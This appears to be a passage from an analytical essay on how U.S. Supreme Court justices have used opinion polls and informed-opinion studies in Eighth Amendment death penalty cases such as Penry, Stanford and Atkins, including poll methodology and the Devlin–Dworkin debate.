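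Polls can add to a count of statutes because pollsters can ask about the death penalty both in general and for people with intellectual disabilities. Asking both questions avoids Justice Scalia's objection to counting states that have no death penalty. In the Texas poll, only 14% of respondents did not support the death penalty, so at least 59% must have supported it in general but opposed it for this group.

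O'Connor did not dispute the figures. She wrote that the sentiment behind them "may ultimately find expression in legislation", which would be an objective indicator the Court could rely on. Too few states had passed such laws by 1989, and Penry had offered no evidence about how juries or prosecutors treated defendants like him. The Court sent his case back for resentencing because his jury could not properly consider his disability and childhood abuse, but it refused to exempt everyone with his condition from execution.

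O'Connor in effect treated the polls as a forecast of legislation, and the forecast was fairly accurate. Georgia already had a ban. Florida passed one in 2001, fifteen years after its poll. The Texas legislature passed one unanimously the same year, but Governor Rick Perry vetoed it because he objected to the procedure it set up, not to the exemption. If the polls were right about what people already believed, however, waiting for legislation allowed executions that the public opposed. According to one count that Scalia cited in *Atkins*, twelve states executed 35 people with alleged intellectual disability between 1984 and 2000.

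On the day it decided *Penry*, the Court also decided *Stanford v. Kentucky* (1989), in which two prisoners used polls to argue against executing people for crimes committed at 16 or 17. Scalia called polls, the views of interest groups and the positions of professional associations "uncertain foundations" for constitutional law. He reasoned that because the Court was being asked to bind every government in the country permanently, a consensus had to appear in laws and in how officials and juries applied them. The syllabus lists Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justices Byron White and Anthony Kennedy as joining this part of his opinion, but not O'Connor, so it had only four votes and was not binding. When *Atkins* reached the Court, a majority had found polls insufficient in *Penry*, but no majority had excluded them as evidence.

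### Footnote 21

In *Atkins*, Justice Stevens based his finding of a consensus mainly on 18 states' bans on executing people with intellectual disabilities. He cited polls only in a footnote to that finding, along with three other kinds of evidence. Professional organizations, including the American Psychological Association, had taken positions against such executions. Christian, Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist groups had told the Court that they all opposed them, though they disagreed about the death penalty in general. Stevens also wrote, citing a brief from the European Union, that the world community overwhelmingly disapproved. Finally, he wrote that polling data showed "a widespread consensus among Americans, even those who support the death penalty," that such executions were wrong.

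He called these factors "by no means dispositive" and said they supported his conclusion because they were consistent with the legislative evidence. He had a precedent for considering professional and foreign opinion, since four justices had considered both in *Thompson v. Oklahoma*. He cited no earlier decision that had relied on polls.

The polls came from a *New York Times* article and from an appendix to a brief by the AAMR. The AAMR was not a party to the case but filed as a friend of the court, which let it submit facts and arguments without putting anyone on the witness stand. It had a position on the question, so it had a reason to collect polls that agreed with it. But Rehnquist, who reprinted the whole appendix to show its weaknesses, cited no poll with the opposite result.

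### Rehnquist's objections to polls as evidence

Rehnquist wrote his dissent mainly to attack this footnote, and Scalia and Justice Clarence Thomas joined him. He argued that legislation and jury verdicts should be "the sole indicators" of American standards of decency. In a democracy, he wrote, the people elect legislatures to respond to their moral values, and jurors apply the community's values to a case they know in detail. He thought legislatures and juries were better placed than judges to decide which punishments the public would accept.

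Rehnquist fairly complained that *Atkins* contained no comprehensive figures on how juries sentenced defendants with intellectual disability. The AAMR conceded in its brief that such decisions were hard to quantify. Rehnquist counted the lack of figures against Atkins, who had the burden of proving a consensus. Sandys, Trahan and Pruss, in *Taking Account of the "Diminished Capacities of the Retarded"*, also observe that the majority paid less attention to jury outcomes than earlier opinions had. A poll is a poor substitute for a verdict, because respondents have not heard the evidence and their answers do not decide whether a defendant lives or dies. This is a reason to give polls less weight than verdicts, but it does not justify giving them no weight, as Rehnquist wanted to do.

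Amar and Amar answer Rehnquist from the text of the amendment in FindLaw's *Eighth Amendment Mathematics Part Two*, the sequel to their article on counting states. They ask why, if judges look at how often states use a punishment to decide whether it is "unusual", judges should not look at what Americans feel to decide whether it is "cruel". Polls are one plausible way to find that out. The argument works well against Rehnquist, who accepted the evolving standards test for the sake of the case. It would not persuade someone who thinks cruelty is a fact about the punishment, which a majority can get wrong.

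Rehnquist also objected on grounds of federalism. He would give polls no weight when a state's elected representatives "have not deemed them persuasive enough to prompt legislative action." On this view polls can never affect the result, because they have no weight unless the legislature has acted, and in that case the statute already counts.

That assumes legislators would act if enough of their constituents wanted them to, which is doubtful for a rare punishment. New Hampshire and New Jersey had carried out no executions in decades, so their legislators had little need to exempt anyone. Texas legislators did pass an exemption, but the governor vetoed it, so the state remained among those that allowed the executions. In a 2001 poll there, 66% of respondents opposed these executions and 17% supported them.

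The appendix also has polls from four other states that had a death penalty and no exemption. Majorities opposed the executions in California (74% in 1997), Oklahoma (83.5% in 1999), Louisiana (68% in 2001), and the two Carolinas, which one newspaper surveyed together in 2000 (64% for a ban). These results partly answer Rehnquist, because they suggest that those states' laws did not reflect what most residents thought. But they cover only five of the twenty states in that position, and none of the polls came from Virginia, whose law the Court was about to override.

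### Professional, religious and foreign opinion

Rehnquist wanted to exclude the rest of the footnote too. He pointed out that the organizations were private and spoke only for themselves. He seems right that their views were poor evidence of a national consensus, since members of the AAMR had chosen to work with people with intellectual disability and were not a cross-section of the country. Their knowledge is more useful at the second step of the test, where the majority reasoned that people with this condition have more trouble controlling impulses and learning from experience, and are therefore less culpable. Psychologists can testify about these difficulties without claiming to know what other Americans believe.

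Religious leaders' views are also weak evidence of their members' opinions, which a poll can measure directly. Scalia called the Catholic bishops' brief "positively counterindicative" because, he said, the bishops' views on crime and punishment were so unrepresentative, even of Catholics, that they were attracting intense national criticism.

On foreign opinion, Rehnquist relied on *Stanford*, which had held that only American conceptions of decency decide the question. He noted that several opinions had cited foreign practice since *Trop v. Dulles*, but that the four justices in *Trop* had never explained why it mattered. He argued, in effect, that European views add nothing to an inquiry into what Americans think. The majority did not answer this argument. *Stanford* had left foreign practice a small role. Where Americans already agree on a practice, other democracies can help show whether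 it is basic to a free society or only a historical accident. That role would not have helped Atkins, who still had to prove that Americans agreed.

### What the questions could prove

Rehnquist then argued that the polls would be unreliable even if the Court were entitled to consider them. His appendix lists 27 results from 1986 to 2001, two of them from a single survey. The table gives nine of these results and replaces the pollsters' older term with the current one.

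| Poll | Question | Against execution | For execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsweek, national, 1995 | Favor or oppose the death penalty if the convicted person had intellectual disability | 83% | 9% |
| Tarrance Group, national, 1993 | Nothing wrong with it "depending on the circumstances", or never "under any circumstances" | 56% | 32% |
| Peter Hart, national, 1999 | Favor or oppose a proposal to prohibit it | 58% | 26% |
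| Field, California, 1989 | Nothing wrong with it depending on the circumstances, or never | 64.8% | 25.7% |
| Field, California, 1997 | Agree or disagree that these defendants should get death for capital crimes | 74% | 17% |
| Caddell, New York, 1989 | Imagine being the last juror to decide the sentence | 82% | 10% |
| Indigent Defense System, Oklahoma, 1999 | Should not be executed, or subject to the death penalty "like anyone else" | 83.5% | 10.8% |
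| Research & Polling, New Mexico, 1990 | Support it in this case (asked only of death penalty supporters) | 57.1% | 10.5% |
| Texas Crime Poll, 1995 | Would severe disability make you more likely to favor or oppose it | 61% "more likely to oppose" | Not given |

Rehnquist complained that most of the questions were categorical. Someone who tells a pollster that murderers with intellectual disability should not receive the death penalty may be thinking of a typical case, and might still accept it for a mildly disabled person who committed an exceptionally cruel murder. The prisoner needed evidence that Americans rejected the punishment for every murderer with intellectual disability.

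The Tarrance and 1989 Field questions, and one in Missouri, did address this by offering a choice between a view that depended on the circumstances and one that always ruled out execution. A majority still chose the second view each time, with results between 56% and 65%. Those figures are well below the 83% in the Newsweek poll, so Rehnquist was right that simple questions exaggerated how many people opposed execution in all circumstances.

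The permissive option in these questions said there was "nothing wrong" with the death penalty depending on the circumstances. Someone who thought it usually wrong but acceptable in rare cases might have disliked both options, and nobody can tell how such people answered. Other surveys recorded the answer "depends", and sometimes a large share of respondents gave it (11% in Arizona, 16% in Georgia and 26% in New Mexico).

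Opposition in the two Field polls of California rose from 64.8% in 1989 to 74% in 1997. This may reflect an evolving moral standard, but the polls are not good evidence of one because the question's wording also changed. In 1989, people who would allow execution in some cases could not have chosen "never" without contradicting themselves. In 1997, they could consistently disagree that these defendants "should be given the death penalty when they commit capital crimes".

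Oklahoma's agency for defending poor people commissioned the state's survey. The question described the people concerned as possibly having a mental age of between 5 and 10, and the only alternative it offered to exempting them was treating them like anyone else. Most defendants with intellectual disability who reach sentencing have it mildly, so a respondent who pictured a five-year-old probably had in mind someone more disabled than most of them. The 83.5% may show firm opposition to executing the most disabled, but it is much weaker evidence about people near the upper limit of the condition, whom *Atkins* also protects.

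The New York question most resembled a jury's task. Caddell's interviewers asked people to imagine that the defendant's life depended on their vote, and 82% opposed a death sentence. But the interviewers described no crime. Scalia argued that blame depends on the depravity of the crime as well as on the offender's mental capacity, and imagined a person with mild intellectual disability who tortures someone to death. None of the questions in the appendix presented such a case.

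The Texas Crime Poll measured only a change of mind, so a respondent could be "more likely to oppose" execution and still support it. The AAMR was wrong to count this result among the polls against the executions. The Hart question, by contrast, was about a legal ban, which is what the Court was deciding whether to impose. Only 58% favored one, perhaps because some people who opposed the executions still wanted to leave juries a little discretion.

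A New Mexico poll provides the best evidence for Stevens's claim about supporters of the death penalty. The pollster asked only the 62% of respondents who supported the death penalty about executing people with intellectual disability, and 57.1% of them opposed it. If everyone else in the sample also opposed these executions, about 73% of the whole sample did.

Leaving aside the questions about a change of mind, every poll result shows a majority against the executions, despite differences in wording, state and sponsor. But the level of opposition varies, and two national polls taken two years apart differ by 27 points. A judge could reasonably conclude that most Americans disliked the practice, but the polls do not establish how many would have ruled it out in every case.

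The polls also give little support to the idea that opinion had changed since *Penry*. The eight results from 1986 to 1989 average 71% against the executions, and the seven from 2000 and 2001 average 67%. The questions and places differ, so the lower average does not show that opposition declined. The results suggest that most people already opposed the executions when the Court found no consensus in 1989, and that legislators took another decade to follow public opinion.

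### Samples and margins of error

Rehnquist's other complaint was that the Court had too little information about the polls. The material presented to it did not include the target population or the sampling method for any of the 27 polls. It also did not include the reasons particular surveys were done or, in a few cases, who did them. For the three polls that Penry had cited in 1989, it did not even include the question.

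A survey's population is the whole group whose opinion the pollster wants to estimate. Adults, registered voters and newspaper subscribers in the same state may think differently, and a sound survey of one group can still mislead a court about another. The sample is the smaller group whom the pollster selects from that population. In a simple random sample, every possible group of that size has the same chance of selection, so the pollster can calculate how far chance alone is likely to throw the result off. The usual formula for a percentage is:

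margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here *p* is the proportion who gave an answer and *n* is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the proportion typically varies between random samples. About 95% of samples give a proportion within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. If 1,000 people answer and 73% oppose an execution, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27/1,000), or about 2.8 percentage points. Halving the margin requires four times as many respondents.

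The appendix gives no sample sizes, so nobody can calculate these margins for the *Atkins* polls. But chance was probably not their main problem. Even for the lowest result, 56%, a random sample of about 270 people would put 50% outside the margin. If the Tarrance and Newsweek pollsters each interviewed 1,000 people, chance could easily explain a difference of three or four points between their results, but not a difference of 27.

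The formula leaves out every error that would remain in a very large sample, and non-response is one of the most serious. Suppose a pollster picks 1,000 people at random, 400 of them answer, and 73% of those oppose the executions. The formula gives a margin of 4.4 points. But if the 600 who did not answer were evenly divided, the figure for all 1,000 would be 59%, far outside that margin. The formula also does not account for a badly chosen population, a leading question, or respondents who give the answer they think the interviewer wants. Pollsters who select people in clusters or weight their answers need a different formula, which usually gives a wider margin.

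Rehnquist said that anyone who wanted courts to credit such surveys should offer them as evidence at trial, where lawyers could cross-examine the sponsors. He pointed to the Federal Judicial Center's manuals, which advise judges on survey evidence. Together, his criticisms make a sensible standard, under which a court should know the population, the sampling method, the exact questions, how the pollster analyzed the answers, and who paid for the survey and why. Firms such as Harris and Field may well have had most of this on file, but Stevens relied on their results without it.

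A trial would work less well for settling what the whole country thinks. Judges in two states could hear different experts and make opposite findings about public opinion. The Supreme Court would still have to choose between those findings, though it would at least have a record of the surveys' faults.

### Scalia's separate attack

In his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Atkins* decision, Scalia called the results of opinion polls irrelevant and awarded the footnote that cited them "the Prize for the Court's Most Feeble Effort to fabricate 'national consensus'". He wanted agreement among states, the kind of consensus that had adopted the Eighth Amendment. On his view, even an error-free poll would be the wrong evidence, because it is a "nose count of Americans for and against".

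This fits uneasily with his opinion in *Stanford*, which said that the U.S. Supreme Court looks to the conceptions of decency "of modern American society as a whole". He also told the prisoners there that they had to persuade the citizens of the United States with their evidence about adolescent psychology. If so, a good poll is relevant to whether citizens have been persuaded. Scalia could answer that persuaded citizens will eventually change their laws. That answer would return him to O'Connor's position in *Penry*, which treats polls as an early sign of a consensus that the Court is not yet allowed to recognize.

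### Whether the footnote changed the result

The Court would almost certainly have decided *Atkins* the same way without the polls. Stevens stated his conclusion before he mentioned them, and the official syllabus, which summarizes the reasons for the decision, leaves them out. Even Rehnquist wrote that the majority had acted "primarily because 18 States recently have passed laws". The comparison with *Penry* supports this. Polls favored the prisoner by similar majorities in both cases, but the Court ruled for the prisoner only in *Atkins*, after many more states had passed bans.

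The polls may still have made the majority's reading of the statutes more believable. Polls in several of the twenty death penalty states without a ban showed that residents opposed the executions, which makes it less likely that the lack of a ban meant approval. Stevens did not spell out this argument, and the footnote does not compare any state's poll with its law.

Two justices in the *Atkins* majority, O'Connor and Kennedy, had refused to rely on polls in 1989. O'Connor's opinion in *Penry* set polls aside until legislation confirmed them, and many legislatures had acted by the time of *Atkins*, so her vote was consistent with that opinion. Kennedy's change is harder to explain. He had joined the part of *Stanford* that rejected polls altogether, and he joined footnote 21 of *Atkins* without writing anything about it.

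Polls can also influence justices who never cite them. *Capital Punishment and Contemporary Values*, an article in the *Law & Society Review*, suggests that the Court upheld the death penalty in 1976 and again in 1987 partly because it feared for its credibility and believed the public wanted the death penalty. The article argues that the justices may have misread the polls, because people who say they support the death penalty often want a harsh and meaningful punishment rather than executions as such. Harris (2003), in a master's thesis, quotes Rehnquist's 1986 remark that any judge who is a normal human being is bound to feel the influence of public opinion. If so, citing the polls openly has some merit, because a dissenter can then print the questions and criticize them, as Rehnquist did.

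Amar and Amar suggest in FindLaw that polls could also help the Court correct a mistaken or outdated finding of consensus. They propose that the justices stay open to signs of a change toward harsher standards, such as nonbinding resolutions, statutes with delayed starting dates, grand jury reports and polls. A poll has an advantage over a statute passed to provoke a test case, since respondents have less reason to answer with the Court in mind. Under this proposal, a justice who cites polls to end a punishment would also have to take later polls seriously if they showed support for bringing it back.

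The Court has not made polls a regular part of its evidence. Justice Kennedy did not base his findings of consensus on them in *Roper v. Simmons*, *Kennedy v. Louisiana* or *Graham v. Florida*. He did cite foreign opinion in *Roper*, as confirmation of the Court's own conclusion.

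## Studies of what people think once informed

People who answered the polls cited in *Atkins* relied on whatever they already knew about the death penalty. Justice Thurgood Marshall had argued thirty years earlier that such answers are poor evidence of a moral standard. In his *Furman v. Georgia* opinion, he wrote that the right question was whether people "fully informed as to the purposes of the penalty and its liabilities" would find it shocking, unjust and unacceptable. He believed they would, but thought few Americans knew the evidence. As he read it, the death penalty deterred murder no better than prison did, courts imposed it mostly on poor and minority defendants, and juries sometimes convicted innocent people.

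Polls at the time gave Marshall little support. Gallup results listed in Jones and Saad's *October Wave 2* (2019) put support for the death penalty at 50% and opposition at 41% in March 1972, three months before *Furman*. By November support had risen to 57%, and legislatures soon passed new death penalty laws. In his 1976 dissent in *Gregg v. Georgia*, Marshall conceded that these laws had "a significant bearing" on what Americans found morally acceptable. But he wrote that even new statutes could not be conclusive if the test was the opinion of informed citizens.

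This makes his view hard to refute with polls, statutes or verdicts, because he could attribute any unwelcome ones to ignorance. Testing it requires informing people and seeing whether they change their minds.

### Tests of the Marshall hypothesis

Researchers usually divide the Marshall hypothesis into three claims:

1. Most people know little about the death penalty.
2. If they learned the facts, most of them would oppose it.
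3. Information will not move people who support it as retribution, meaning that they think murderers deserve to die.

Vidmar and Sarat (1976), in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, reported the first well-known test of Marshall's prediction that a majority would oppose the death penalty once informed about it. In 1975 trained interviewers questioned 181 randomly selected adults in Amherst, Massachusetts. Support fell after people received information about the death penalty, particularly about its practical effects. Marshall cited the study in *Gregg* as confirmation, but later researchers pointed out that the drop might not have been large enough to leave a majority opposed. Amherst is also a college town, and a sample of 181 has a margin of error of about seven points even as an estimate of opinion in the town.

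Many later tests, several of which the criminologist Robert Bohm worked on, used university courses, which can convey far more than an interviewer can. Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991), in *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, found that participants knew little beforehand and that knowledge made little difference to opinions based on retribution. Only some of the tests supported the prediction that an informed public would oppose the death penalty.

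Bohm's group also followed 120 undergraduates who had taken a month-long course on the death penalty in Alabama in 1988 or 1989. The students read Hugo Bedau's *The Death Penalty in America*, attended lectures, heard a guest speaker, watched videos and held discussions. Bohm, Vogel and Maisto (1993) sent all of them a questionnaire two to three years later, and 88% replied. Bohm and Vogel's *More Than Ten Years After* reports these results and those of a later round, in which only 69 of the 120 took part. General support for the death penalty fell significantly during the course, returned to its starting level within two to three years, and was slightly higher after more than ten. The students' stated willingness to take part in capital punishment themselves did not change significantly at any point.

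It's unclear which of these results reflects the students' informed opinion. If they had forgotten the facts, the later answers were uninformed again, and the drop at the end of the course is the better measure. But the later answers are better if the students remembered the facts and were no longer influenced by the instructor and their classmates, which is also possible. A court would have the same difficulty with any study that measured opinion only once, just after people had learned something.

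*Knowledge and Death Penalty Opinion* (Lee, Bohm and Pazzani, 2014) compared students in a death penalty course with students in another criminal justice course. Students again knew little at the start, but learning more did not reduce their support. Supporters with high scores on a retribution index kept their opinions, which the researchers treat as strong evidence that retribution explains why some people resist the facts. However, supporters with low scores also kept their opinions, and if everyone resisted the facts, the result is only weak evidence for that claim.

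The newest test appears to be Harmon and colleagues' *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition* (2022), which examined whether particular kinds of information are associated with opposition. An instructor of death penalty classes collected data from 122 people. Knowledge was significantly related to an increase in opposition, which the study describes as qualified support for the hypothesis.

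This research provides good evidence that people know little about the death penalty, but much weaker evidence that facts would turn a majority against it. None of these studies could show whether facts would have that effect across the whole country. Students who choose a course on the death penalty are not typical Americans. When the instructor also collects the answers, some students may say what they think the instructor wants to hear.

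### Retribution and the facts that matter to it

A recent national survey suggests that many people support the death penalty even though they already accept one of Marshall's facts. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans favor the death penalty for those convicted of murder* (2026) reports a July survey of U.S. adults in which 66% favored the death penalty and 59% said it does not deter serious crime. These percentages add up to 125%, so at least 25% of respondents favored the death penalty while believing that it does not deter serious crime. Evidence about deterrence is unlikely to change their minds. In the same survey, 68% called the death penalty morally justified for crimes like murder.

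Retributive supporters may still respond to other facts. *Executing the Innocent* describes a study that gave information about wrongful convictions to participants, many of whom were probably retributivists. Support dropped at every point on a scale of agreement. The result needs more rigorous testing, but it makes sense. Someone who wants murderers to get what they deserve has a reason to care whether the prisoner is guilty, though not whether executions deter other people. The Death Penalty Information Center counts 203 people since 1972 who were sentenced to death and later exonerated, according to KJZZ's *Amid talk of public execution, public opinion on death penalty is split* (2026).

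How far information changes a person's opinion depends on whether it bears on their reasons for holding it. Retributivists may therefore change their minds if the information bears on retribution, and a study that teaches mostly about deterrence and cost could make support look firmer than it is.

### Whether mixed evidence divides people further

Marshall assumed that the facts point one way and that people would accept them. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) studied how people respond to mixed evidence. They recruited 48 undergraduates, some for capital punishment and some against it, and showed each of them two purported studies of deterrence, one that seemed to confirm what the student already believed and one that seemed to contradict it.

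Both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted. They reported shifts in their beliefs as they read each study, and by the end the two sides were further apart, although everyone had seen evidence for both views. If most people reacted this way, informing the public would harden its disagreements and might never produce a consensus.

But the effect seems to be less common than the experiment's fame suggests. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and found polarization over capital punishment when people reported how their own attitudes had changed. This is weaker evidence than comparing their answers before and after reading, because people may misjudge how much they have changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) counts people as polarized only if they move from a moderate position to an extreme one, not if they start neutral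 and settle on a moderate view. It finds that such polarization happens but is infrequent. *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022) notes that experiments on other subjects have also had mixed results on whether balanced arguments moderate opinions or polarize them.

Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that people who evaluate the evidence without bias can still polarize. For example, someone who has read ten sound studies with one result has reason to look for mistakes in an eleventh that contradicts them, while someone who has read ten different studies may have reason to trust it. If that is right, giving everyone the same short briefing will not make them equally informed, because they bring different knowledge to it.

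### Support with and without an alternative

Even a short poll question can inform people by naming the sentence a murderer would otherwise receive. Gallup has long asked whether people favor the death penalty for murder, without mentioning an alternative. It has separately asked whether the death penalty or "life imprisonment, with absolutely no possibility of parole" is the better penalty. The table shows the results for years when Gallup asked both questions.

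| Year | Favor the death penalty | Death penalty is better | Life without parole is better | Support lost when Gallup offers a choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 72% | 56% | 34% | 16 points |
| 1991 | 76% | 53% | 35% | 23 points |
| 2001 | 67% | 54% | 42% | 13 points |
| 2006 | 65% | 47% | 48% | 18 points |
| 2010 | 64% | 49% | 46% | 15 points |
| 2014 | 63% | 50% | 45% | 13 points |
| 2019 | 56% | 36% | 60% | 20 points |

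The 2019 results come from two separate samples in the same month. A majority of one favored the death penalty, and a larger majority of the other preferred life without parole. Gallup says this was the first majority for life without parole since it began asking the question 34 years earlier. The two results are compatible because about a fifth of Americans must have accepted the death penalty without thinking it the better punishment.

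Gallup's latest figure for general support is lower still, with 49% of adults in favor of the death penalty and 45% opposed (Jones, 2026, *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*). Support had not been below 50% since 1971. According to Angelus News' *Poll*, Gallup interviewed people from October 1 to 19, starting the day after Tennessee tried and failed to execute Christa Pike, and considers the result statistically similar to the previous year's 52%. Gallup's most recent figures for the choice between the two punishments are from 2019. If offering that choice still lowered support by 13 to 23 points, between 26% and 36% would now pick the death penalty, but this is only an extrapolation.

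The historian Daniel LaChance told KJZZ that support for the death penalty is "a mile wide and an inch deep", and that it drops again when pollsters offer an alternative that also includes payments to the victim's family.

The question that offers a choice between death and life without parole is closer to the decision that many capital juries face. But an Eighth Amendment case is about whether a punishment is unacceptable, and a person can prefer life without parole while thinking death acceptable for some murders. Answers to this question therefore overstate moral rejection of the death penalty, while answers to the general question overstate how many people want courts to use it.

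The difficulty remains when polls ask directly about morality. In June 2026, 52% told Gallup that the death penalty was morally acceptable and 39% that it was not, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Public Opinion*. The 52% is 16 points below the share who called it morally justified in Pew's survey a month later. Pew's question mentioned murder, which may explain part of the gap. Results also depend on how people take the survey. Pew Research Center's *Greater support for death penalty in online panel surveys than telephone surveys* (2026) shows that in September 2019, 65% of its online panel favored the death penalty, compared with 55% of people reached by telephone. Some people may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they favor executions.

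### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll is designed to measure considered opinion without relying on students or a one-sentence prompt. The political scientist James Fishkin first described the method in 1988. The organizers poll a random, representative sample of citizens and then invite them to meet, in person or online. The organizers also publish balanced briefing materials and send them to participants. Participants discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the original questions again, and the organizers compare the two sets of answers.

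A deliberative poll avoids several weaknesses of the classroom studies. Its participants resemble the public more closely, no single instructor supplies all the information, and outsiders can inspect the briefing materials. Participants also have to hear from people who disagree with them, so the poll comes closer than an ordinary survey to the open debate that Sparrow has in mind when he writes about public conscience.

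The best-known American example is America in One Room, which brought a representative sample of voters to Grapevine, Texas, for four days in September 2019 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment. They became less polarized in all five areas, which is encouraging after the 1979 experiment, in which students drew further apart. However, the death penalty was not on the agenda, and policy disputes that allow compromise may differ from the question of whether the state may kill.

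The method also has limits as legal evidence. People who agree to spend several days talking about politics may differ from those who decline. The group discussions can influence the result, for instance if a few confident people dominate them. Opinions may drift back afterward, as they did among the Alabama students, so organizers would need to survey the participants again after a year or more. The discussions also don't change the opinions of people who did not attend.

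### Informed opinion as evidence in court

That last limit is a legal problem as well as a practical one. In *Atkins* the Court said it applied the standards that "currently prevail", but informed opinion is an estimate of what people would say in conditions most of them will never experience. Marshall could answer that the Court in *Weems* spoke of public opinion becoming "enlightened", and that an opinion based on false beliefs about how a punishment works is hardly a moral standard. This answer has some force, because if people support a penalty only because they think it saves lives, and it does not, their support shows that they value saving lives but tells us little about whether they would accept the penalty for its own sake.

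Someone still has to decide what an informed person knows. Marshall's list consisted mainly of facts that count against the death penalty. A prosecutor could fairly say that an informed citizen should also know what the murderers did and how the victims' families have suffered. Even the facts on Marshall's list are open to argument, so a court would have to decide what is true about deterrence before deciding who was informed about it.

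The choice of information can shift opinion in either direction. Researchers gave each of 187 undergraduates one-sided material, either for or against the death penalty. Opposition fell significantly among those who initially opposed it, while those who initially favored it did not change significantly. A state that wanted evidence that informed citizens accept executions could commission a similar study and report the result accurately.

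A court that wanted to use such evidence should therefore examine the briefing materials as closely as the sample and the questions. It could ask the opposing parties to agree on the materials or let each side write half. It could also require a comparison group that received no materials, and it would want to know whether the change in opinion lasted. These precautions would let a judge see how much the result depended on which facts people were given, though they would not make those facts a neutral set.

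Marshall had no study of this kind in 1972. He reviewed the evidence himself and predicted that informed Americans would reach the same conclusion he had. Any judge who does this is likely to predict agreement, because judges who have studied a subject consider themselves informed and expect other informed people to agree with them. Without data, an appeal to informed opinion is hard to distinguish from the independent judgment that the justices are supposed to exercise separately.

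## Whether majority opinion should fix a legal standard

Even if pollsters could remove all these faults and a judge knew exactly how many informed Americans condemned a punishment, the judge would still need a reason to treat that number as law. The Eighth Amendment does not mention majority opinion. Critics object to using majority opinion to set the standard for four reasons: rights exist to restrain majorities, a majority may be expressing prejudice, opinion can become harsher, and the amendment still means what it meant in 1791.

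A perfect poll also wouldn't settle how large the majority has to be. An essay from the Civitas Institute argues that judges who appealed to "evolving standards" avoided asking whose standards they meant, since Americans are as divided over capital punishment as over other moral issues. If an accurate poll finds that 55% condemn a punishment, the result doesn't give a judge a reason to override the other 45%.

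### Rights as limits on majorities

In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely objected that it makes no sense to let the majority's values decide how far a right extends, because the right protects people whom the majority might otherwise mistreat. Prisoners facing execution are few and unpopular, and in almost every state they cannot vote. If most Americans came to approve of a cruel punishment, a test that followed public opinion would stop protecting prisoners when they most needed it.

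Farrell's example of interracial marriage shows how this could happen. The Supreme Court struck down state bans on such marriages in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967). A year later, Gallup found that 20% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. Although *Loving* was not an Eighth Amendment case, a Court that had followed an accurate poll would have upheld the bans.

The best reply is that the majority that sets the standard can be different from the majority that threatens the prisoner. In *Coker v. Georgia*, for example, the Court used national standards to protect a prisoner from execution by one state. Officials can also depart from their own voters' standards. A prosecutor may seek the death penalty in a notorious case even though most local people oppose it for that kind of defendant. A court that enforces the local standard then restrains the prosecutor without harming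 a minority.

This reply works for punishments that most of the country has given up, but it does not help a prisoner whose punishment has national support. That prisoner has to rely on the justices' independent judgment, which they may be unwilling to use against a clear national majority. The justices could answer Ely by treating a consensus as sufficient but not necessary to bar a punishment, so that public opinion could add to a prisoner's protection but not take it away. They would then have to defend some of their rulings entirely on moral grounds, which the search for a consensus has usually let them avoid.

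Ely read the ban on cruel and unusual punishments partly as a guard against severe penalties that fall arbitrarily, or on groups to which the lawmakers do not belong. A judge who took this view would study who receives a punishment and would find a poll on whether people approve of it of little use.

### Prejudice and moral conviction

The second objection comes from a British dispute about whether the criminal law should enforce morality. In 1957 a government committee under John Wolfenden recommended decriminalizing private sex between consenting men. The judge Patrick Devlin criticized the committee's reasoning in a 1959 lecture, *The Enforcement of Morals*. He argued that a shared morality holds a society together, so society may use the criminal law to defend that morality.

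Devlin proposed to identify the shared morality through the judgment of an ordinary juror, which he said might be "largely a matter of feeling". He required "a real feeling of reprobation", not just a majority's dislike of a practice, and he expected any twelve people chosen at random to agree on it after discussion. By that standard, even Devlin would have rejected a poll in which 60% of respondents condemned something as proof of a shared morality.

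The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied in a 1966 article, *Lord Devlin and the Enforcement of Morals*. He agreed that lawmakers should care about their community's morality, but he objected to Devlin's account of "what counts as the community's morality". In what Dworkin called the anthropological sense, a group's morality is whatever attitudes its members have. In another sense, a view counts as a moral position only if it meets certain conditions, and Dworkin thought that only such positions deserved a lawmaker's respect.

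His main condition is that people be able to give reasons for their view, though they need not have a philosophical theory. He excluded four kinds of reasons:

- **Prejudice.** The person thinks less of others because of something they cannot help, such as their race.
- **Mere emotion.** The person finds the conduct sickening but cannot explain what is wrong with it.
- **Rationalization.** The person relies on a factual belief so implausible that they would not accept such weak evidence on other subjects.
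- **Parroting.** The person only repeats what everyone else is supposed to believe.

The view must also be sincere and reasonably consistent. Someone who opposes executing people with intellectual disability because they have difficulty controlling their impulses should also be troubled by executing other people who have difficulty controlling theirs. If they aren't, that reason may not explain their view.

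The polls in *Atkins v. Virginia* measured attitudes in the anthropological sense, because pollsters asked whether people opposed executing prisoners with intellectual disabilities, but not why. Some respondents probably had good reasons based on culpability, while others may have found the idea upsetting or wrongly imagined that most of these prisoners had the minds of small children. Dworkin wrote that a lawmaker's claim of moral consensus rests on a sense of how the community reacts and "is not itself based on a poll." He added that this sense should include the grounds people usually give.

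Devlin's defenders can answer that most people's convictions would fail such an examination, including many good ones. He thought that educated people had no special authority over moral questions in a democracy, and a test that rewards skill at giving reasons favors them. But the best reply on behalf of the Eighth Amendment cases is that Devlin wanted to use public feeling to justify punishing people, while the justices in *Atkins* cited it to stop a punishment. If some of that feeling was irrational, nobody was put to death because of it.

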